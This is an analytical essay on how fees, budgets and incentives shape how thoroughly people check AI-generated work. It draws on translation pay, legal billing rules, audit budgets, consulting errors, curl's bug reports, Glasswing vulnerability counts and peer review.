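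Even by Amazon's account, a person using an AI tool did not catch its wrong answer, which contributed to an incident. Reviewing the code might not have helped, because the mistake was in the tool's advice. None of these reports shows that output targets led anyone to skip a check, so the case is weak evidence for the multitask theory.

A sign-off rule would also have taken a lot of senior engineers' time. If ten junior engineers each submit ten AI-assisted changes a week, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, their senior colleague needs 25 hours a week to review them all. A senior engineer who doesn't get those hours will probably approve many of the changes without reading them properly.

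In an October 2026 memo to the company's developers, Amazon's engineering leaders called measures such as the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex (published by Terkowitz, 2026, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They also wrote that AI usage and similar measures correlate well with the results that matter, and that they expect this to continue for some time.

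Both claims can be true. A team that merges a lot of code may well be a good team when nobody rewards the count, but the correlation can weaken once people are rewarded for raising it. Counting reviews as well as code changes wouldn't solve this, because a developer who approves 20 pull requests in an hour without comment would get 20 times as much credit as one who spends the hour reading a single pull request carefully.

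## How professional fees set the time for checking

A freelancer or a professional firm has to fit checking into the time the fee covers. A translator who gets €15 for a page and wants to earn €30 an hour has half an hour for the page, including checking. Clients could pay for more time, but they often can't tell whether the extra checking was done.

Economists call this kind of service a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs well after a repair may not know whether it needed the new part. Likewise, a client who receives a tidy market report can't easily tell whether the consultant traced its 100 claims to their sources or only skimmed it.

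Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran experiments on a market like this. Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and gains 10 if it is solved. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while a thorough one costs 6 and fixes both. Only the expert knows which problem the client has. A client who doesn't use an expert gets 1.6.

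If experts care only about money, they give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one. Clients expect this. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 to them on average, and competition pushes the price down to 3. The client gains 2 and the expert gains 1. If experts gave every client the right treatment, the problem would always be solved at an average cost of 4, and the two sides would share 6 instead of 3. They lose half of the possible gain because clients won't pay extra for a treatment they can't confirm.

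When people played both roles, the markets did better than the theory predicted, because experts were more honest and clients more trusting than it assumes. Making experts responsible for solving the problem made the market more efficient, but letting clients see which treatment they had received didn't. This suggests that a record of the checking may not be enough, since a client who can see that a reviewer spent 20 minutes on a report still doesn't know whether it needed two hours. However, the clients and experts in the experiment met only once, so the experts had no reputation to protect.

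### How one price for everyone drives out checking

Clients can also inspect the work themselves. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models when this is worthwhile. Cao's subject is competition between work built on years of human learning and work done mostly by AI, but the same reasoning applies to checked and unchecked reports. A buyer inspects only if:

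g × Δq ≥ c_v

Here g is how reliably an inspection distinguishes the two kinds of work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Δq is the difference in their value to the buyer, and c_v is the cost of the inspection.

Suppose a checked report is worth $400 to a client and an unchecked one is worth $150, because of the errors it is likely to contain. An inspection costs $150 and has a reliability of 0.5. Inspecting gains the client 0.5 × $250 = $125, which is less than it costs, so clients don't inspect. They then pay every supplier the same price, based on the average quality of what is on offer. If a share λ of the reports are checked, that price is:

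λ × $400 + (1 − λ) × $150

Suppose ten suppliers each sell the same number of reports. Six check their work. Two of these spend $200 on each report, two spend $220 and two spend $240. The other four sell unchecked AI drafts that cost them $20 each. Then cheap AI attracts ten more suppliers who don't check.

| Suppliers who check | Suppliers who don't | Price of a report | Who can't cover their costs |
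|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | $300 | Nobody |
| 6 | 14 | $225 | The two who spend $240 |
| 4 | 14 | $206 | The two who spend $220 |
| 2 | 14 | $181 | The two who spend $200 |
| 0 | 14 | $150 | Nobody |

All the careful suppliers are profitable at the start, but they all eventually go out of business. Each time a pair leaves, average quality falls, which lowers the price and pushes out the next pair. The result is the same if the careful suppliers stay in business but stop checking.

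The market loses less value than the fall in quality suggests. A checked report created between $160 and $200 of value after costs, and an unchecked one creates $130. If checking had cost $280 a report, the market would have been better off without it.

The example assumes that inspections are too expensive for clients. If an inspection cost $100 instead of $150, clients would inspect, and careful suppliers could charge more. Cao's simple condition also leaves out the mix of suppliers. Once almost no suppliers check their work, an inspection rarely finds a careful one, so clients have even less reason to pay for an inspection.

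Cao doesn't estimate these quantities for any real market, but gives examples of evaluators who don't inspect closely. In one, the AI-detection company GPTZero examined 300 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference and found that at least 50 contained invented citations. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these papers without catching the invented citations. The reviewers could have looked up every reference, but that takes hours, and peer reviewers are usually unpaid.

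Translation agencies describe something close to the pooled price. *Beyond words* (Palmer, 2026) reports on research into companies that sell marketing translation. Buyers struggled to see what they would get from a better service and often took a recommendation to buy one as a sales pitch, so they chose on price by default. Palmer warns of a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't recognise quality and bad products drive out good ones. This is the sellers' view, and those who sell expensive translation have an interest in it. Some clients may have understood the difference and decided that the cheaper version was good enough.

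### Paying translators by the word

Translation agencies increasingly ask freelancers to correct a machine translation instead of translating a text from scratch. They pay less for this work, called *post-editing*, because they expect it to take less time. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that one big agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, said that agencies had cut rates per word by about half.

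Such a cut sets a time limit even if the agency never mentions one:

minutes available per unit = 60 × fee per unit ÷ desired hourly earnings

At $5 per minute of video, a translator who wants to earn $40 an hour can spend 7.5 minutes on each minute of video. At $1.50, the limit is 2.25 minutes. For a 45-minute episode, the time available falls from more than five and a half hours to about one hour and 40 minutes. If the machine's draft saves 70% of the work, the translator still earns $40 an hour. If it saves only half, doing the job properly takes 2.8 hours and pays $24 an hour.

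According to Palmer, when post-editing takes longer than the rate assumes, translators can put in the extra time at a loss or let the quality drop. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine translation thoroughly is "two or three times harder" than translating, because the translator has to examine both texts closely at once.

*Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 176 freelance translators in Belgium and 194 in Switzerland. The next table uses the average rates that agencies paid Belgian respondents and assumes 250 words to a page. The last column shows how long a translator can spend on a page and still earn €33 an hour, the average that agencies paid for post-editing when they paid by the hour. That average is a rough benchmark because only seven people reported an hourly rate.

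| Work | Fee per word | Fee per page | Minutes per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | €0.10 | €25.00 | 45 |
| Post-editing | €0.06 | €15.00 | 27 |
| Revising a person's translation | €0.03 | €7.50 | 14 |

Moving from translation to post-editing removes 18 of the 45 minutes. The actual loss is often larger, because the agencies also discounted 81% of the post-editing jobs they priced by the word, typically for text that repeats earlier work.

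Belgian agencies already paid about €0.10 a word for ordinary translation in 2018, so the survey doesn't show a collapse in the price, although inflation has reduced what that amount buys. Most of the pressure on time seems to come from agencies reclassifying translation as post-editing.

Whether 27 minutes is enough depends heavily on the translator. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recorded professionals post-editing medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main experiment, 24 translators worked on the same texts. The fastest handled more than 300 characters a minute, or about five minutes a page, which would earn around €180 an hour at €0.06 a word. Others were far slower. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing times when it included the translator and the passage, but only 41% without them. A flat rate per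 word therefore leaves some translators plenty of time to check and others very little.

Slower translators didn't improve the text noticeably more than faster ones. This is reassuring about people who naturally work quickly, but unlike the radiology pilot, the experiment didn't make anyone work faster than usual. It also included 13 planted serious errors, such as inverted numbers or negated statements. Translators whose screens highlighted suspicious passages corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators without highlights, so some professionals missed serious errors even without an imposed deadline.

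Some agencies pay according to how much the translator changes, which can be worse for checking than a low rate per word. *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training* (Girletti and Lefer, 2024) describes an exercise in which students priced the same post-editing jobs in different ways. The table applies the exercise's rates to one of its texts, which had 196 words, and converts each fee into time at the exercise's hourly rate of €30.

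| How the agency pays | Fee | Minutes the fee covers |
|---|---|---|
| €0.08 per word | €15.68 | 31 |
| By edits, if the translator changes 20% of the text | €7.84 | 16 |
| By edits, if the translator changes nothing | €1.96 | 4 |

A translator has to read a good machine translation as carefully as a bad one to find out that it is good. Paying by edits rewards corrections, including needless ones, but pays almost nothing for confirming that a text needs no changes. As machine translation improves, more of the work is this poorly paid checking.

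Most of the freelancers in the survey who said how they wanted to be paid for post-editing preferred an hourly rate (59 of 81 in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland). But Belgian agencies paid by the word in 63 of the 79 cases that respondents described.

The survey also suggests that low rates don't force everyone to rush. Stress and time pressure didn't stand out among respondents' complaints, and several said they had too little work. A translator with an empty afternoon loses no other income by spending an extra 20 minutes checking a page. The pressure to hurry is greatest for people who can fill the time with other paid jobs, or who need to do so to pay the rent.

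A short check is also appropriate for a lot of text. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, suggest matching the amount of automation to a text's value, its risk and how long people will use it. A short-lived online review needs much less checking than instructions for a hospital patient, but a standard post-editing rate can allow the same number of minutes for both.

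### Paying lawyers by the hour

Professionals who bill by the hour do not lose income by checking AI output. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend ten hours on a court document, for a bill of $4,000. With AI, the lawyer spends 15 minutes preparing the instructions and three hours checking the draft. The bill falls to $1,300, of which $1,200 is for checking. A lawyer who skips the check saves three hours but loses the $1,200.

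A busy lawyer could earn the same $1,200 by spending those three hours on another client's work, so the fee gives no reason either to favour checking or to skip it. But courts can penalise lawyers who file invented citations, which is a reason to check whatever the fee.

Lawyers who bill by the hour must charge for the time they actually spend, not the time the work would have taken without AI. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, said this in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics guidance on generative AI (LawNext, *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI*, 2024). In the opinion's example, a lawyer who takes 15 minutes to enter the information for a draft may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the result for accuracy and completeness.

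The rules allow lawyers to charge for checking, but clients may not want to pay for it. A client who knows that the draft took a minute to produce may ask why the lawyer needed three hours to read it. The lawyer might have been careful, slow or dishonest, and the client can't tell which. In a credence goods market, a fee per word encourages experts to cheat by doing too little, while an hourly fee encourages them to cheat by doing more than the client needs or charging for work they didn't do. Clients who pay by the hour therefore have good reason to question long checks, even when the lawyer is honest. If the client in the example refuses to pay for more than one hour of checking, the bill drops to $500 and the lawyer has to do the other two hours for nothing or leave them out.

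A flat fee avoids arguments about hours, but under ABA Formal Opinion 512, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI makes the job much faster. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, accepts the opinion's limits on hourly billing but finds its limits on flat fees potentially troubling. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* also criticises the opinion's treatment of fees but praises much of the rest.

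Virginia treats reasonable fees differently. The Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901*, which the state's Supreme Court approved, also requires hourly bills to reflect actual time. But in judging whether a fee is reasonable, the proposed text "does not equate reduced time with proportionately reduced fees", as quoted in *Bar proposes ethics opinion on generative AI* (Boleman, 2025). The text refers to lawyers' investment in learning to use AI and the continuing value of their judgment. The Oklahoma Bar Association's *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance* includes the ability to verify AI output in what clients pay for.

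This disagreement may matter less for checking than it seems, because a lower fee can still pay for careful checking if both sides count the checking as work. If the flat fee for the document was $4,000 and falls in proportion to the lawyer's total time, it becomes $1,300, which still covers three hours of checking. If the client instead treats the AI's drafting time as the whole job and offers $500, the fee no longer covers those hours.

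### Fixed fees and audit budgets

Auditors usually check a company's accounts for a fee agreed in advance, so every extra hour of checking reduces the audit firm's profit. Investors, lenders and others who rely on an audit mostly don't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee, and they can't see how thoroughly the auditor tested the accounts.

Suppose an audit costs the client $100,000 and takes 800 hours that cost the firm $100 each, leaving a profit of $20,000. The client asks for a 15% discount because the firm now uses AI. To keep the same profit on $85,000, the firm has to do the audit in 650 hours. If AI saves 150 hours, the firm can do that without cutting any other work. If it saves only 50, the firm must cut another 100 hours of work or accept half the profit.

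Audit firms turn the fee into a time budget for each part of the job. Junior staff who go over budget can look inefficient. To avoid this, they can work extra hours without recording them, which protects the quality of the audit but makes the same budget look achievable for next year. Or they can mark a step as complete without doing it, which auditors call *premature sign-off*. The file then looks the same as it would after a proper check.

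Researchers had linked tight budgets to less thorough checking long before AI. David Otley and Bernard Pierce surveyed senior audit staff at large firms in Ireland and reported in 1996 that those who found their budgets harder to meet admitted to more shortcuts. In a 2003 survey of Australian auditors by Paul Coram, Juliana Ng and David Woodliff, a majority admitted to sometimes cutting corners in ways that reduced audit quality. If anything, these anonymous admissions probably understate the problem. They don't show how often a shortcut led to a missed error, and some of the skipped steps may have been pointless.

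In 2014, Michael Ettredge, Elizabeth Fuerherm and Chan Li reported that companies which paid unusually low audit fees during the 2008 recession were more likely to have misstatements in their accounts. This fits the theory that fee pressure reduces checking. But a company in financial trouble has a reason both to demand a lower fee and to make its accounts look better, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of low fees from the effect of financial trouble.

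Clients now cite AI when they ask for discounts. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had pressed its auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on the savings from AI. The fee fell by about 14%. KPMG knows more about auditing than almost any other client, so it may have judged the savings correctly. The lower fee alone doesn't show that Grant Thornton did less checking.

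Audit firms may not know how AI has affected the quality of their work. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reported that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. The finding doesn't show that quality fell, and AI may well have improved some audits, because it can test every transaction in a ledger where a person would test a sample. But a firm that doesn't measure the effect can't tell a client whether a 15% discount would mean cutting wasted time or useful checks.

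### Deloitte's partial refund

A client can accept work without noticing its errors, as Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did with the A$440,000 report it commissioned from Deloitte Australia. The report reviewed the rules and software used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department first published it in July 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte apologised in October 2025.

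Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which was not mentioned in the original. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

AI very probably invented the references, since language models are known for this kind of error and the team had used one. But Deloitte didn't publicly explain how the errors got in or why nobody caught them, and no published evidence shows that a tight budget or a deadline led anyone to skip a check. The A$440,000 fee could certainly have covered the few hours needed to look up the references. The case is good evidence that a large fee doesn't guarantee a basic check, but it does little to show that low fees cause people to skip one.

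The case also shows why the client's own checking matters. Rudge found the errors because the department published the report and he knew the field. Many consulting reports stay inside the organisation that paid for them, where an invented reference could go unnoticed for years.

### Whether reputation pays for checking

The pooled-price example assumes that clients know nothing about individual suppliers. In practice, many clients hire the same firm repeatedly, and a firm that expects to lose a client after a bad error has a reason to check. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models this for businesses that resell AI answers. In the model, the client can't see how hard the business checks, but notices a wrong answer and leaves for good after the first one.

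Nobody checks unless the two sides care about future business, and even then checking is possible only if the client pays well above the cost of the answer and the check. In the model's numerical example, the AI's answer costs 0.05 and is wrong 20% of the time, and a check that costs 0.125 halves the error rate to about 10%. Skipping the check saves 0.125 but makes the business about ten percentage points more likely to lose the client, so the business gains by skipping it unless the client's future business is worth at least 1.3. The example assumes that income in the next period is worth 95% as much as income today, so the business must make a profit of about 0.19 on every answer for future business to be worth that much. This requires a price of 0.36, although the answer and the check together cost only 0.175.

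A client who negotiates that price down to 0.20, perhaps to remove what looks like excessive profit, also removes the professional's reason to check, because a client who brings in almost no profit isn't worth keeping. Demanding an AI discount carries this risk even when the discounted fee still covers the cost of the work.

Reputation also does much less to sustain checking when clients are occasional. If future income counts for half as much as income today, perhaps because the client may not need another report, the price needed to sustain the same check rises to 1.54. In the example, the less demanding users would not pay this, because a correct answer is worth only 1 to them. Iyidogan and Ozkes also find that businesses check harder when more of their users have a lot to lose from an error, which suggests that checking is more likely to persist in law and medicine than in entertainment.

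The model's most doubtful assumption is that clients notice every wrong answer, because buyers of a credence good often don't. If clients notice only a quarter of the errors, the profit needed on each answer in the model doubles from 0.19 to 0.38. Reputation therefore works least well for the errors that clients most need a professional to catch.

Some evidence suggests that reputation improves expert services. Erlei cites a 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings led to better outcomes for customers, while letting customers diagnose the problem themselves did not. But customers can rate only what they notice, so ratings probably discourage overcharging and obvious failures more than they encourage checks that prevent hidden failures.

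Firms may also be able to attract clients by letting them confirm how work is checked. In another of Erlei's experiments, experts could delegate their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. When clients could see the goal, experts who told the model to care about the client as well as themselves won business from those who chose pure self-interest, and the market became much more efficient. The gains disappeared when clients couldn't see the goal. Clients in the experiment also knew that the disclosed goal was the real one, whereas a firm can put "expert-reviewed" on its website whether or not it is true.

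Large law firms look like the best example of clients paying for trust. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), the largest US firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 on nearly the same number of billable hours. Cheap AI hadn't forced them to compete by cutting prices. In the paper's model, clients pay more for an expensive firm when a lot depends on the result. Raising the chance of a good outcome by two percentage points is worth $20,000 on a $1 million matter but only $400 on a $20,000 one.

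The higher revenue doesn't prove that clients reward careful checking, however, because price-sensitive work may have moved to cheaper firms, leaving the expensive ones with clients who care little about price. Suppose a firm bills 50 hours at $1,000 and 50 at $600. If it replaces 20 of the cheaper hours with expensive ones, its revenue rises by 10% with no change in total hours or hourly rates. Zhang and colleagues note that a real price rise and a change in the mix of work look the same in the overall figures. They also found that demand grew faster at lower-priced firms, and that much of the shift between firms began before generative AI.

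Translators' pay suggests that working directly for clients can raise the fee for checking machine output. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, Swiss freelancers who post-edited (corrected machine translations) for direct clients mostly charged by the hour. They charged an average of 94 francs, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising a person's translation. Swiss agencies that paid by the hour for post-editing paid about 50 francs, although only six people reported such a rate. Direct clients may value careful work more when they know who does it. But translators who can find their own clients may also be better or more experienced than those who can't, and the Swiss respondents averaged 22 years in the profession.

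## When other people pay for the missing checks

Many people who end up dealing with unchecked AI output never agreed to it, unlike a client who buys a badly checked report and has at least agreed to the price. They include colleagues who receive the output by email and volunteers who maintain free software.

### What one skipped check costs ten readers

Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a market summary, skips the 30-minute check and emails it to ten colleagues. One figure is wrong, so the totals don't add up, and each colleague spends 10 minutes working out why. The analyst has saved 30 minutes but the readers have lost 100, so the company is 70 minutes worse off. This is a small version of the externality that Catalini, Hui and Wu model for whole firms.

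The company's time records would still show a gain. The analyst logs 30 minutes less for the summary, while the ten readers log their combined loss of 100 minutes under whatever they were working on. If the company surveys its staff about AI, the analyst will truthfully report saving half an hour, but the readers may not report anything because they weren't using AI.

Suppose that all eleven people skip the check. Each saves 30 minutes on their own summary and loses 100 minutes on the other ten summaries, so everyone is 70 minutes worse off. But anyone who goes back to checking spends 30 minutes on it, and the whole benefit goes to the other ten people.

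Skipping the check can save time overall. If only one summary in five contains an error, the ten readers together lose an average of 20 minutes per summary, which is less than the check would take. Readers can also reduce the loss by talking to each other. If the first reader finds the error and warns the other nine, who each take a minute to read the warning, the total falls from 100 minutes to 19. The worst case may be that nobody notices the error, because then no one loses any time but ten people use the wrong figure.

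### Workslop

*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularised the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the person who receives it. The researchers, from Stanford's Social Media Lab and the workplace coaching company BetterUp, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers, although BetterUp elsewhere gives the number as 1,004. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve.

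Respondents would have spent most of those two hours even if the sender hadn't used AI. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB magazine that AI added only about 20 minutes to each incident. Axios pointed out that people sent each other bad memos long before chatbots.

BetterUp's best-known figure is a cost of $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. This assumes that 40% of them each lose $186 worth of time a month. If only 20 of every 116 minutes lost are due to AI, the loss falls to about $32 a month for each affected employee, or $1.5 million a year for the company.

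The survey's numbers are also hard to reconcile. At a wage of $48 an hour, $186 is the cost of about two incidents a month. But respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*. If two incidents are 15.4% of the total, respondents receive only about 13 pieces of work a month, which seems very low for an office job.

These results depend on what recipients remembered, and they often had to guess whether the sender had used AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells managers help with fixing it. The survey is decent evidence that many people are annoyed by what their colleagues send them, but poor evidence of how many hours they lose. One of its more believable results is that 53% admitted to sending workslop at least some of the time, because people have little reason to exaggerate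 that. Many respondents probably both sent and received workslop, like the eleven colleagues in the example.

### curl's bug reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. A small team maintains it, led by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. The team relies on outsiders to report security flaws, and for years it paid them rewards for real ones.

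The amount of work a report creates for the curl team depends little on how long the report took to write. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the team's seven members. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

Cheap AI makes it profitable to send reports that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and a report has a 1% chance of earning it. The expected reward is $10, so nobody would spend five hours writing the report by hand, but anyone whose AI can write it for $1 has an expected profit of $9. A person who sends 100 of these reports spends $100 and expects to earn $1,000. If the curl team needs three hours to assess each one, it spends 300 hours and can expect to find one real flaw.

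Stenberg first tried to make reporters do more of the checking. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he asked them to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day, but public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026, curl ended the rewards.

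The reports kept coming, and by May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). But they had become much better. Stenberg (2026, *ignore the slop*) wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the new problem was "high volume, high quality". Ending the rewards may have put off the least careful reporters, but AI models were also improving, and curl's experience can't show how much each contributed.

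A correct report makes more work for curl than a false one. After confirming the flaw, someone has to write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. In May Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this. In June he apologised to contributors who had nothing to do with security, because the reports had kept him from reviewing their pending changes.

In November 2026 Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single automated email. A curl maintainer had requested the reports by signing the project up for Anthropic's free scanning service. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts.

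| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports described something that needed fixing, unlike the reports of invented flaws in 2025. The AI's main mistake was labeling ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. The curl team had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, and might have confirmed a few more under the old one.

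Stenberg complained that the reports were far too long. Some included a nearly correct fix, but most still required some human work, and 11 of the bugs were still unresolved two weeks later. Many of the bugs had never affected a user. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Aisle, a security company, also uses AI to search curl's code, but its engineers do more of the follow-up work themselves. Its findings have led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else's, and its employees have contributed dozens of changes to curl. Stenberg (2026) had only praise for the arrangement in *A curl audit by Aisle*. Maintainers therefore seem to object less to the use of AI than to the amount of work the sender leaves them.

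### Real flaws waiting for a fix

Anthropic has been doing the same thing on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. The next table compares its May totals, quoted by Openwall (2026), with the November totals on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 2026 | November 2026 |
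|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled.

A critical count by Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), looks worse. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which gained only 15 fixes between September and November. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4%.

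The two counts use different definitions. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's broader total was 421 when Garrity examined it in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). It rose by 208 over the next two months or so, so maintainers were still fixing flaws. But at roughly 100 fixes a month, they would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 flaws still waiting, even if Anthropic reported no more. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain some of the sharp tone.

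Many of the reports were also recent, so the low share of fixes is unsurprising. Some flaws may never need a fix, because the affected code is hard to reach or the project doesn't consider them a risk.

At first the bottleneck was confirming findings before they were reported. Anthropic pays outside security firms to do this, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings. It has since sent many findings to maintainers without this check. These make up 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 63%, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. Some projects asked to receive findings this way, but the maintainers are now doing a check that Anthropic used to pay for.

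The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, so maintainers probably waste less time on false reports than curl's maintainers did in 2025. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. The severity labels are less useful. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. A maintainer with 50 reports, nearly all labeled high or critical, still has to read them to decide which to fix first.

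Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws he reported. He has an interest in the comparison, and 120 reports across 15 projects are easier for maintainers to handle than thousands. But the result fits curl's experience with Aisle.

Only the avoidable part of this work is an externality that AI companies impose on maintainers, such as dealing with duplicates, inflated severity ratings and reports that take an hour to read when a paragraph would be enough. The rest was worth doing anyway, because the flaws were already there and attackers with similar tools could find them.

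### Invented references in peer review

Peer reviewers are usually unpaid, so an author who doesn't check a paper can leave the checking to them for free. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero reported that it had scanned 4,841 of the conference's accepted papers and found invented references in just over 50, or about 1.1%. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so the rate is probably a reliable minimum.

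Suppose a paper has 50 references and each takes a minute to look up. The author can check them all in 50 minutes, but if three reviewers each do it instead, it takes 150 minutes in total. For all the papers submitted in 2025, that is about 18,000 hours of authors' time or 54,000 hours of reviewers' time. In practice, reviewers mostly skip this check, and the errors reach readers. An invented reference may do readers little harm. The conference's organisers rightly said that it doesn't necessarily invalidate the paper's content, but it is a reason to wonder what else the authors didn't check.

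AI research was booming between 2020 and 2025, so AI writing tools don't explain all of the growth in submissions. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of their effect. Scientists posted between a third and 60% more papers, depending on the field, after they seemed to start using language models. But the researchers had to infer AI use from the wording of abstracts, and scientists may take up AI when they already have a lot to write.

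Reviewers can pass the work of checking back to authors. Pangram, another company that sells AI detection, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a conference of similar size. An author who receives such a review may spend hours answering objections that nobody thought through.

### What AI costs its own users

People who use AI also spend time correcting it. In a January 2026 survey by Workday, which sells personnel software with AI features, workers spent nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI fixing its output. Workday relied on workers' own estimates, as BetterUp did.

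Those estimates can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks by 16 programmers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster. They had accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its code.

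The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, although the data were also compatible with a small slowdown. Many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. The gap between what people believed and what happened is the more lasting result, because nearly every figure for time saved or lost at work comes from asking people.

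Humlum and Vestergaard's independent study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 2023 and 2024. It found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of them, including some who didn't use chatbots. Teachers, for instance, had to work out whether students had written their own homework.

### Why nobody has a total

To estimate the total time lost, someone would have to multiply the number of unchecked outputs by the share that cause trouble, the number of people who deal with each one, and the extra minutes each person spends. Nobody has measured all four in the same setting. Researchers have good counts of reported flaws and a fair count of invented references, but no record of the hours that maintainers and reviewers spent on them. The only estimate of minutes is for office work, and it relies on people's memory.

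Adding the existing figures together would also count some hours twice. A programmer who spends an hour repairing a colleague's AI-written code could report that hour both as workslop and as time spent fixing AI output. Some of the hours also produced something useful, such as a safer version of curl. None of these figures include the errors that nobody notices, which could easily matter more than the lost time.

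### How recipients push back

Recipients can charge a fee for submissions. In the example of the $1,000 reward, a $20 fee would deter anyone whose report has a 1% chance of being right, because the expected reward is only $10. It would have little effect on a reporter with a 50% chance, whose expected reward is $500. IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference, introduced a $100 fee in 2026 for papers whose authors had also submitted others. A well-funded laboratory can easily pay that, but a student in a poor country may not be able to, even if the student has checked the work carefully.

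A quota doesn't depend on money. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit hardly affects newcomers, who rarely have six applications to send. But it stops a productive researcher from submitting a seventh good one, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to check the first six.

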